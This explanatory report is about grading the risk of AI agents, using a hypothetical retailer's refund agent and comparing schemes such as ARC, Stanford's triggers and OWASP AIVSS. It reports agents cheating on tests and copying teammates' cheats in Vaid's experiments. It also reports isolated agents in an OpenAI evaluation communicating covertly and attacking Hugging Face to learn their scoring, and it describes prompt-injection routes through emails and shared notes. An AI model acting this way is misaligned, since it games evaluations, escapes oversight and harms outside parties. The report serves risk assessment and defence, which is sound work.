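The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, while the code itself shows other agents a method they can use even after a rejection. For the retailer, blocking a bad refund might not be enough if other agents can still read how the first one tried to get it through.

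In the first round, when the shared record was still empty and agents had no teammate's cheating to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, but only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it. Some of what looks like a team effect can therefore come from how the developer describes success.

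To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the overall share of agents that cheated had risen from 11% to 30% when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and was 12% when they posted warnings.

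The cheating did not always last. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting each task with a fresh agent may prevent much of the carry-over.

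These figures do not predict how agents behave in ordinary work, because every task contained a test that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of the agents, and other models behaved differently. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this ranking may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

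The comparison still matters for risk tiers because an assessor who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have measured a 7% cheating rate, yet the same model, under the same rule against cheating, cheated 94% of the time alongside certain other agents. Testing the whole team is safest but expensive. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a partial substitute, which is to measure how each agent responds to errors in its input and combine those measurements to predict how strongly errors will spread through the system. In its experiments, this method captured the relative strength of the spread across models and workflows. The retailer could at least test its refund agent on mistaken messages from the order agent as well as on correct ones.

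### Does the arrangement change how far errors spread?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. The study, led by researchers at Google, covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and computing budget for each arrangement. It is the source of a striking figure, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times:

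| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents work | Alone | Separately; a last step joins their answers unchecked | By debating with one another | Under a coordinator that checks their work | Under a coordinator, with some direct messages |
| "Error amplification" | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
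| Failures relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Average reasoning turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |

The 17.2 figure estimates, from logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more results are wrong. Kim and colleagues estimate that tasks failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. The fourth row, calculated from their average completion rates, shows an even smaller effect, with independent agents failing 18% more often than a single agent and the other teams failing about as often as a single agent. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination. These results do not justify multiplying an agent's risk score by 17.

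The type of task made a much bigger difference. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel. Independent teams did 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. A refund also follows a sequence (find the order, check the policy, pay, write to the customer), so a team would gain little from working in parallel. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. The benchmarks also count unfinished tasks, whereas a risk tier should reflect harmful actions.

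Later work has not reproduced the ranking. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that a planted error quickly reached most agents in groups with a central hub or many connections, but built up more slowly in decentralised ones. Kim and colleagues, however, had found the least amplification with a central coordinator. Both results are plausible, because a coordinator that checks the work can stop an error before it reaches anyone else, while one that accepts the error will pass it to everybody.

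*From Spark to Fire* borrows its mathematics from models of infectious disease. In the simple case where every agent exchanges messages with k others, a new error initially spreads if:

k × β > δ

Here β is the rate at which an agent picks up the error from each neighbour, and δ is the rate at which agents correct it. If each agent has six neighbours and agents correct 30% of errors in each round, the error spreads when β is above 5%. With only two neighbours, β would have to exceed 15%. The retailer can therefore slow the spread of an error by removing unnecessary links between agents as well as by improving their checks.

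A team can also tolerate some failures very well. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents share findings through a common store and don't wait for one another. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% both with and without an eighth agent that failed at every step. But the failing agent published nothing, and it did much less harm than o3 did in AI Village, where the failure was a believable claim.

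### When separate agents turn out to be connected

Researchers decide which agents in an experiment can communicate, but real systems may contain connections that nobody intended. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated one such case with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

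In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep fully isolated from one another. Some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used to install software. About 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board there, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation scored their work. Together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

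Each of these was nominally a single agent, so an assessor would have left the "other agents" box blank. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts any channel through which one agent can affect another as a link, including a shared file system. An assessor should therefore list what the agents share, such as accounts, storage, software services and memory, as well as the messages they are supposed to exchange.

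The retailer could overlook the same problem in version 3. Suppose it runs 50 copies, one for each open case, and all of them can read and edit the notes on customer accounts. A fraudster who gets one copy to write a false instruction into those notes may influence every copy that reads them later. The retailer could test whether the copies are separated by having one leave a harmless marker and checking whether another can find it.

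One incident cannot show how often isolation fails. Most of the agents in the evaluation never joined the message board, and many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake, much like the agents in Vaid's experiments. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and lacked a small part of the communications. To analyse the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Even so, an intention to keep agents apart does not count as a control in a risk assessment until someone has tested it.

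### The case for splitting permissions

Several agents can also be safer than one. In its advice on OpenClaw, the open-source agent program, IMDA warns against a single "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access. It recommends several agents with narrow roles instead, so that an attacker who takes over one agent gets only that agent's tools.

In version 3, the agent that reads customers' messages can also search orders, pay refunds and send emails. In version 4, the retailer could let only the email agent read messages and give it no access to orders or payments. How much this helps depends on what the other agents do when the email agent asks them for something:

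| What the fraudster controls | Version 4, if software checks every request against the order | Version 4, if agents carry out any request from a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The email agent | Can send misleading emails, but gets no false refunds or other customers' records | Can get records and refunds by asking for them |
| The coordinating agent | Can request refunds, but only valid ones go through | Can search, pay and email, just like version 3 |

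If a fraudster takes over the first agent with probability p, and the rest of the system carries out a share q of its false requests, the attack succeeds with probability p × q. Suppose p is 2%. If the other agents and their tools stop 90% of false requests, q is 10% and the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, a tenfold reduction. If they stop none, q is 100% and the attack still succeeds 2% of the time, so splitting the permissions has not reduced the risk.

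Splitting the work can also introduce errors, because each handoff can cause a misunderstanding. Suppose each case in version 4 involves three handoffs and each handoff garbles 0.5% of cases. That adds about 15 errors a day to the existing ten. At $50 each, the added errors cost the retailer another $750 a day.

Now take the five fraudsters a day from the earlier example, each with a 2% chance of success, which gives one successful attack about every ten days. The value of splitting depends on what such an attack costs:

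| Loss from one successful attack | Daily loss without splitting | Daily loss if splitting stops 90% of attacks | Daily saving, before $750 in handoff errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (a capped refund) | $20 | $2 | $18 |
| $8,333 | $833 | $83 | $750 |
| $100,000 (a leaked customer database) | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

If the most a fraudster can get is one refund, coordination costs far more than splitting the work saves, but if one agent could leak the whole customer database, splitting is well worth it. The handoff error figures used here are invented, and the true cost could be lower. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralised teams completed almost exactly as many tasks as single agents but needed nearly four times as many reasoning turns, which also gives reviewers a longer log to read.

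The retailer can reduce both problems by replacing free-text messages between agents with a fixed form. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot to arrange a flight. When the chatbot passes the request on in free text, the booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent sees that the "departure airport" field is empty and asks for it. A form for refunds could contain only the order number, the amount and a reason chosen from a list, so a fraudster would have very little room to pass instructions through the email agent to the refund agent.

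Some of these protections don't require several agents. A payment tool that checks each refund against the order would protect version 3 just as well. Version 4 does add a separation between the agent that reads strangers' messages and the one that can search customer records. The retailer loses that separation if all four agents log in with the same account, because each then has the permissions of the whole group.

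### Can low-tier agents form a high-tier system?

Splitting permissions can also make a dangerous system look safe on paper. Suppose the retailer has three small agents, each of which a member of staff has certified as low-tier:

- One summarises customers' emails for the support team.
- Another searches order records and compiles a daily list of common problems.
- A third posts updates to the shop's public help page.

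Each agent has one of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: the first reads untrusted text, the second has access to private data, and the third can communicate externally. Then somebody connects them so that the help page responds automatically to customers' complaints. A fraudster's email could now lead the second agent to look up other people's orders and the third to publish them. The system has all three dangerous properties, although nobody has changed any agent's permissions. Under a rule that gives a system the tier of its riskiest agent, this one would still be low-tier.

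Limits on individual agents can fail in the same way. Fifty agents that may each pay out $200 a day can together lose $10,000 a day.

A cautious assessor would therefore start by grading connected agents as if they were one agent with all of their permissions, then lower the grade only where software blocks a route between them. If the second agent can send only totals, such as "37 late parcels", no customer's address can reach the help page, and the three agents need not be in a high tier. Two agents that can only search public web pages and exchange summaries would be low-tier from the start, because even with their permissions combined they couldn't leak private data or damage records.

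## Rules that move an agent to a higher tier

Grading an agent's approval steps, tools and links to other agents produces several scores, and a scheme needs a rule for turning them into one tier. Averaging the scores can hide one grave risk among mild ones. In a scheme that scores twelve characteristics from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk), an agent with eleven 1s and a 3 for irreversible actions averages 1.17. An agent with ten 1s and two 2s, one for remembering a conversation and one for reading internal documents, has the same average. Scoring more characteristics makes this worse, because a single 3 among 1s raises the average of four scores by 0.5 but the average of twelve by only 0.17.

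An override rule lets one characteristic set a minimum tier, regardless of the other scores. US federal agencies apply such a rule to their computer systems. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls it the "high water mark". An agency rates the harm from losing each of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high, and the system takes the highest of the three ratings. NIST reasons that the three depend on one another, so a compromise of one usually affects the others eventually. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can also alter records and shut the system down. This argument is weaker for characteristics that have little to do with each other, such as an agent's memory and its power to make payments.

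### A precedent from car safety

ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires stricter engineering when drivers are less able to avoid harm from a fault. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4, how often the car is in the relevant situation) and controllability (C0 to C3). At C0, drivers can generally avoid the harm, and at C3 they can barely avoid it, if at all. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the sum of the three ratings determines the integrity level. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, the strictest. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no level.

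A steering fault that could kill someone (S3) in a very common driving situation (E4) gets level B if drivers can easily correct it (C1), because the ratings add up to 8. The same fault gets level D if nobody can take the wheel (C3), which raises the sum to 10. The 2018 paper predicts that controllability will reach C3 in most cars at driving-automation level 3 or above. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that older parts inherit stricter requirements when an automated system relies on them, which raises costs.

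NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, applied the standard to automated lane centring, including at automation level 2, where drivers must keep watching the road. It considered this level once with an engaged driver and once with a driver who can't take over immediately because of foreseeable misuse of the system. An assessor could treat the approval button in version 2 of the refund agent the same way, giving one grade for a careful employee and another for an employee who approves everything.

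The standard is a precedent for raising a tier, but not for an override based on autonomy alone. A minor hazard in an uncommon situation (S1, E2, C3) has a sum of 6 and gets no integrity level, even though the driver can do nothing about it. NHTSA points out that the most severe hazards can also get a low level if they are rare or easy to control. The override comes after engineers have combined the factors within each scenario. NHTSA's method then gives each hazard the worst level found in any of the 48 driving scenarios it drew up.

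The controllability scale assumes an attentive driver, so it does not transfer directly to a driverless car. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating whether the car can reach a safe state by itself in time. It also compares the fallback designers claim with the fallback that tests support, because a car designed to pull over can't do so if the hard shoulder is blocked. For an agent, the equivalent would be a tested mechanism that blocks a payment or stops the agent without waiting for a person.

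### How ARC assigns a tier

The Responsible AI Institute's ARC framework, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, relies on overrides. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, calculates the average, and selects one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The tier then follows from these rules:

- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5.
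- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift an agent to medium if it is on the border between low and medium.
- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Multi-agent systems** take the highest tier of any agent in them.

The table applies the rubric to the first three versions of the refund agent. It assumes that each version remembers a conversation only until it ends, and that nobody watches version 3 as it works.

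| Dimension | What earns 1 / 2 / 3 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Approval of every action / a person can step in / no real-time oversight | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task / one department or function / whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions / chained steps / continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises / creates or changes content / executes transactions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
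| System reach | One internal system / several / other domains or companies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user / a team / the whole organisation or the public | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory / memory within a session / long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full / partial / none, or effects that cascade | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone / supervises agents / directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
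| Data sensitivity | Public / internal or confidential / regulated or most valuable | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None / limited / across sessions or by inference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained / several controlled / external or through many tools | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total (average)** | | 14 (1.17) | 16 (1.33) | 24 (2.00) |
| **Highest score** | | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Autonomy level** | | L1 | L1 or L4 | L5 |
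| **Tier** | | **Medium** | **Medium** | **High** |

Version 1 does not qualify for the low tier because it remembers the conversation and reads confidential records. Version 2 could be at L1 or L4, depending on how much of the case the employee handles, but its scores of 2 make it medium either way. Version 3 is high for four separate reasons: it has no real-time oversight, it executes transactions, it can send data out by email, and it is at L5.

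For version 4, the assessor must score each agent. Without human approval or monitoring, all four are high. If an employee watches the system live and must approve unusual cases, the agents drop to L4 and their autonomy scores to 2. The order agent is then medium because it only reads confidential records. The coordinating agent is also medium, with a 2 for supervising other agents. But the refund agent still scores 3 for executing transactions, and the email agent still scores 3 for its external connection, so the whole system inherits their high tier.

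### How much depends on the assessor

These scores involve judgement, and Liu and colleagues name subjectivity as one of ARC's main limitations. The rubric gives anything "public-facing" a 3 for blast radius. Taken literally, this would make version 1 high-risk because it talks to the public, and place it above version 2, whose drafts only an employee sees. The table gives version 1 a 1 for both blast radius and autonomy, following the paper's example of a knowledge assistant, a type that includes customer-facing FAQ agents. Data sensitivity is just as uncertain. Order records contain names and addresses, so an assessor in a country with a data protection law could reasonably call them regulated and score them 3. That score alone would put every version in the high tier.

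Following the paper's examples can also lower an agent's tier. Its sample transaction agent scores only 1 for action authority, although Liu and colleagues define such agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions, which earns a 3 in the rubric. It scores 2 for persistence, although its history carries over between sessions, which should also earn a 3. These scores put it in the medium tier. A retailer that copied this profile for a supervised version 3 would get a medium rating instead of the high one it would get by following the rubric.

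Testing whether assessors agree would show how serious the problem is. In a pilot reported in *Agentic Accountability*, three independent annotators applied a different tier scheme to 177 recorded AI incidents. Their agreement on tiers ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues report no such test. Their scores for seven types of agent illustrate typical deployments rather than assess real systems, and they have no data on whether agents in the high tier cause more harm. The pilot doesn't settle that either, because it included no harmless agents for comparison.

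### What ARC's rules do

**The average score never changes an agent's tier.** Apart from the autonomy level, only the highest score matters. If every score is 1, the average is 1, so the low tier's limit of 1.5 excludes nothing. If the average is at least 1.5, some score must be 2 or 3, which already makes the agent at least medium. Liu and colleagues keep the average because they believe it helps to separate low from medium.

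**Autonomy counts twice**, as one of the twelve dimensions and as a separate level. This would give it extra weight in an average, but when only the highest score counts, the level mostly repeats the dimension score. An agent at L3 or L4 acts without approval of every step, so it should already score at least 2 for autonomy and be in the medium tier. The separate level matters most at L5. If the retailer hires someone to watch version 3 but gives them only an off switch, the autonomy score might fall to 2, but the agent stays at L5 and therefore in the high tier. The same rule puts Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent in the high tier, although it can hardly harm anyone.

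**Long-term memory is enough for the high tier.** Liu and colleagues give the example of a knowledge assistant that remembers users between sessions and works with regulated data. They rate it high because it scores 3 on both persistence and data sensitivity, but either score alone would be enough. If version 1 started remembering which language each customer prefers, it would move from medium to high, the same tier as version 3, which can pay out money. Memory creates risks because a planted instruction can survive into later conversations. A short list of language preferences is much harder for an attacker to exploit than a free-text memory, but both get the same score under the rubric.

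**None of ARC's dimensions covers exposure to untrusted text.** Meta's Rule of Two lists this exposure as one of three dangerous properties, and prompt injection depends on it. ARC covers prompt injection in a checklist for coding assistants, but the checklist affects only the choice of controls, not the tier. Two agents with the same memory, data and tools therefore get the same scores even if one takes instructions only from staff and the other reads emails from strangers.

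**ARC doesn't count the added risk of connecting agents.** If the three small agents that handle emails, order records and the help page are connected, ARC gives the system the tier of its riskiest agent. If the help-page agent was already high because it publishes outside the company, the system is high too. It would stay high even if software blocked every route to the order records, because creating or removing a dangerous link between agents doesn't change the tier. Liu and colleagues plan to extend ARC to multi-agent systems. Until then, an assessor could score the connected agents as a single agent.

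### The case for caution

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too restrictive and reply that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". They argue that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products designed with governance in mind are more likely to survive future laws. They also acknowledge, as a counterexample, that England's National Health Service introduced ambient voice technology despite its high-risk features, and they credit the technology with drastically improving clinical efficiency.

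Their principle is sound when the high-risk property can cause serious harm by itself. An agent that can wipe a hospital's records is dangerous even if it has no memory and works alone. But some low-risk properties limit the harm that a high-risk one can do. For example, the power to make payments is less dangerous if software limits each payment to a few dollars.

An override can make financial sense even when most of the agents it catches are harmless. Suppose a full review costs $5,000 and prevents an average loss of $200,000 when an agent is dangerous. The override saves money if more than one in 40 of the agents it sends to review is dangerous. An override for agents that can make uncapped payments probably meets that threshold, but one for agents that remember a customer's preferred language probably doesn't.

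### Stanford's shorter list of triggers

Stanford University also lets one feature put a system in the high tier, but it has only three triggers:

- The system handles, or makes tool calls that affect, administrative data, high-risk data or protected health information.
- It can operate with some autonomy across the university's main record systems without human oversight.
- It can take actions that are irreversible or hard to reverse.

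Under Stanford's rules, autonomy moves a system to the high tier only if the system also lacks oversight and works across important records, so the calculator agent stays out of that tier. Long-term memory isn't a trigger. Besides the difference in the number of triggers, Stanford's second trigger describes a dangerous combination of features, whereas each of ARC's describes a single feature.

Stanford's wording lets an agent match more than one tier, because "any of the following" introduces the lists for all three. An agent that only searches patient records matches the low tier because it is read-only, and the high tier because it handles health information. Stanford doesn't specify which tier then applies. The cautious reading is that the highest one does, since otherwise the triggers for the high tier would have little effect.

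If the retailer's order records count as equivalent to Stanford's administrative data, versions 3 and 4 are high because their tool calls change those records. Version 1 could be moderate or high. Stanford gives customer service chatbots as an example of the moderate tier, but version 1 does "handle" customer records, which could make it high. The same is true of version 2, and its approval step wouldn't rule out the high tier, because the data trigger applies with or without oversight.

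Stanford also puts every system in one of three deployment categories: individual, internal workflow or external-facing. Version 1 would be external-facing, a category with its own precautions, such as telling customers that they are talking to an AI. The retailer can therefore account for the public's exposure without moving every public chatbot into the high tier, which a literal reading of ARC's blast radius would do.

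### When nearly every useful agent is in the top tier

Of the seven types of agent in Liu and colleagues' illustration, four are high, three are medium and none is low. Even a coding assistant that only suggests the next few lines is medium. The illustration doesn't count real agents, but its result is unsurprising given the rules. Twelve scores of 1, 2 or 3 can combine in 531,441 ways. One combination gives the low tier, 4,095 give medium and the other 99% give high, before the assessor considers the autonomy level. Real agents aren't spread evenly across the combinations, but each dimension added to the list gives them another way to reach the high tier.

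Scoring more dimensions also gives assessors more chances to make a mistake. If each score has an independent 3% chance of being wrongly set at 3, an agent that doesn't deserve a 3 on any of twelve dimensions has about a 31% chance of getting at least one. Averaging the scores would dilute a mistaken 3, but with an override, a single one can raise the agent's tier.

European water law has shown similar problems with its "one out, all out" rule. Under the EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, the worst-scoring element determines the status of a whole river or lake. Lawmakers wanted to stop good results from masking a critical problem. Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson (2026), in *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*, review the criticisms. The rule makes assessors more likely to fail a healthy river, which can lead to spending on unnecessary measures. It also hides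 progress, since a river that fails on one element can get the same result as one that fails on many. Doorn and colleagues conclude that the EU should replace the rule.

The comparison is limited because water status is also used to measure progress, while a risk tier mainly determines how much care an agent needs. But in both cases, hiding progress weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose the retailer has an employee watch version 3 and approve unusual refunds, and limits the agent's emails to standard messages sent to the address on the order. The agent's scores for autonomy and data egress fall from 3 to 2, and its autonomy level falls to L4. It stays in the high tier because it still executes transactions, so a manager who wants a lower tier has no reason to pay for either improvement.

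An overcrowded top tier also makes it harder to scrutinise the agents that need it most. If 57 of an organisation's 100 agents are high-risk and its specialists can examine 20 a year, they must either choose among the 57 by some other method or examine each one less carefully. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* describes an agent wrongly labelled a "helpful assistant" that executes transactions, reaches several internal systems and runs without human review. Few people would object to a high tier for that combination, but ARC would give an agent the same tier just for being able to execute transactions.

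NIST has two remedies that keep the override. After the high water mark sets the level, an agency can tailor the safeguards, for example by removing one that doesn't apply, if it documents a risk-based reason. It can also subdivide a level that contains many systems. *RA-2(1) Impact-Level Prioritization*, a NIST control reproduced by myctrl.tools, gives the example of splitting moderate systems into low-moderate, moderate-moderate and high-moderate. The retailer could similarly rank its high-tier agents by the largest loss each could cause in a day and examine the highest-ranked ones first.

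A scheme can also use fewer or narrower triggers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) caps how much tools add to an agent's score, so a long list of tools can never lift an agent out of the lowest tier. One of its example agents has 60 tools but can only read, and it stays in the lowest tier. An agent with the maximum scores for both impact and autonomy always goes to the highest tier. The cap avoids penalising an agent for having many harmless tools, but it is risky if a single tool can do great damage and the impact score doesn't reflect that.

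Like the car engineers, the retailer could also grade each way an agent might fail, considering the agent's features together, and then use the worst grade. If version 1 remembers language preferences, the worst failure involving that memory might be a reply in the wrong language, which doesn't justify a high tier. For version 3, the worst failure involving memory might be a fraudster's note that triggers uncapped payments with nobody watching, which would justify one. A low cap on payments would lower the grade for that failure, giving the retailer a reason to add one. This method takes longer than filling in twelve scores, and it works only if assessors think of the right failures. A few overrides would still be useful for powers too dangerous for the retailer to rely on having foreseen every failure, such as the power to delete all its records and their backups.

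## Numerical scores that add autonomy to severity

Under an override rule, an agent with one risky feature gets the same tier as an agent with six. A numerical score is meant to count every risky feature by combining autonomy with the severity of what could go wrong. OWASP's AIVSS adds a score for the agent's features to the severity score of a software flaw. *Recursive Governance* multiplies autonomy by impact and then adds a score for tools, while the Cloud Security Alliance multiplies all its factors together.

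### How AIVSS scores a flaw

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) explains that the base score covers the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across user environments. In version 4.0, an analyst rates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and what damage would follow. Those ratings correspond to one of 270 entries in a score table, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). The base score doesn't reflect how freely an agent acts or how easily a planted instruction can redirect it.

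OWASP designed AIVSS, its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, to fill this gap. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and was still current in July. The assessor takes the CVSS base score, rates the agent on ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculates:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

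AIVSS score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97 because OWASP sees little difference between a published exploit and a real attack on an agent, since the exploit may be only a few sentences of ordinary language. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards (the default), 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

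Suppose the retailer's order-search program has a flaw, with a base score of 5.0, that sometimes shows a customer part of someone else's order. Versions 1 and 3 of the refund agent both use the program. Suppose also, for the table, that version 3 has no cap on refunds, can email any address, and uses different accounts for the payment and email systems.

| Factor | What earns 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
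|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No action without a person / acts alone in non-critical or test settings / acts alone in live systems | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | None or read-only / tightly limited writing / broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Structured inputs only / ordinary language for answering questions / ordinary language directs actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings / uses a few narrow signals / broad signals drive decisions | 0 | 0.5 |
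| Non-determinism | Same result every time / limited variation / high variation, weak limits | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable / partial logs / nobody can trace its reasons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory / memory within a session / long-term memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account / limited switching / takes on roles as it goes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Isolated / one or two known agents / complex coordination | 0 | 0 |
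| Self-modification | None / its own prompts or settings / its tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **2.0** | **6.0** |
| **Uplift** | (10 − 5.0) × (sum ÷ 10) × 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.91 |
| **AIVSS score** | 5.0 + uplift, with no mitigation | **6.0, medium** | **7.9, high** |

This ranking makes sense because the same flaw deserves more urgent attention in an agent that can pay and email strangers than in one that only answers questions.

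AIVSS scores each flaw in a particular agent, not the agent as a whole. Version 3 of the agent could have five flaws and five scores, or no score if nobody has found a flaw. Even without a score, it could misread the returns policy and pay out hundreds of mistaken refunds. OWASP therefore recommends that a committee decide each agent's tier, using both the scores and its own judgement.

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, adds that AIVSS works only for flaws in the public CVE catalogue. That claim is too strict, since OWASP's own worked examples are invented scenarios without CVE numbers. Westcott's company, Spektion, sells a different way of finding risky software. But his complaint that most organisations lack the expertise to fill in the scores is plausible, since OWASP requires detailed knowledge of both the agent and AI security.

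### An uplift that shrinks as flaws get worse

OWASP calls agent features a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but the formula doesn't multiply the base score. It fills part of the gap between the base and 10, and a severe flaw leaves only a small gap. For an agent with version 3's factor sum of 6.0:

| Base score | Uplift | AIVSS score | Score divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.66 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
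| 5.0 | 2.91 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 9.0 | 0.58 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

A scale that stops at 10 has to compress high scores to some extent. But the expected-loss argument for treating autonomy as a multiplier implies that autonomy adds the most risk where a failure would do the most harm, and this scoring method adds the fewest points for autonomy in those cases.

The previous public version averaged the CVSS score with the agent score, so it could rate a flaw below its CVSS base score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used that version and gave one threat 6.3 despite a base score of 8.9. Version 0.8 scores a flaw below its base only if the assessor gives credit for safeguards.

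Autonomy by itself has little effect in version 0.8. At the default threat multiplier, going from requiring approval for every action to requiring none adds at most 0.485 points for a flaw with a base score of 5.0, and less than 0.1 for one with a base score of 9.0. The increase is the same whether the agent can spend millions or has no tools, because the formula adds the factors together.

OWASP's own justification has this problem. It describes a database flaw with a base score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor unprompted. OWASP says these abilities raise the severity from high to critical, but maximum scores for autonomy, tools and language raise the result only to 8.6, which is still high. It becomes critical only if the scores for the other seven factors total at least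 2.0.

All ten factors have equal weight, so several mild features can outweigh the two most dangerous ones, autonomy and tool access. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant gets 0 for tools and 0.5 for autonomy, but high marks for features such as memory and opacity raise the flaw's score from 2.1 to 7.1, which is high. A payment program, by contrast, could follow fixed rules, keep full logs and have unlimited power to move money without approval. If it got full marks for autonomy and tools and 0 for everything else, a flaw with the same base score would score 3.6, which is low.

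The uplift also pushes scores together. OWASP works through ten examples, each with a factor sum between 6.5 and 9.5 and no mitigation:

| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AIVSS score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

According to OWASP, the uplift can significantly change the ranking of flaws. In these examples it reverses only one pair. Cascading failures between agents rise from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtake identity impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both final scores are critical, so a security team that follows OWASP's advice would treat the two flaws as equally urgent anyway. High scores are expected because the examples describe dangerous scenarios, but the scores help a team less in choosing where to start when seven flaws are critical than when three are.

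### How safeguards change the score

The mitigation factor can affect the score far more than autonomy does. OWASP describes the CVSS base as a risk floor, but the mitigation factor reduces the base as well as the uplift. For example, if an agent with a factor sum of 6.0 has a flaw with a base of 9.0, the score is 9.6 without safeguards and 6.4 with strong ones, well below the base.

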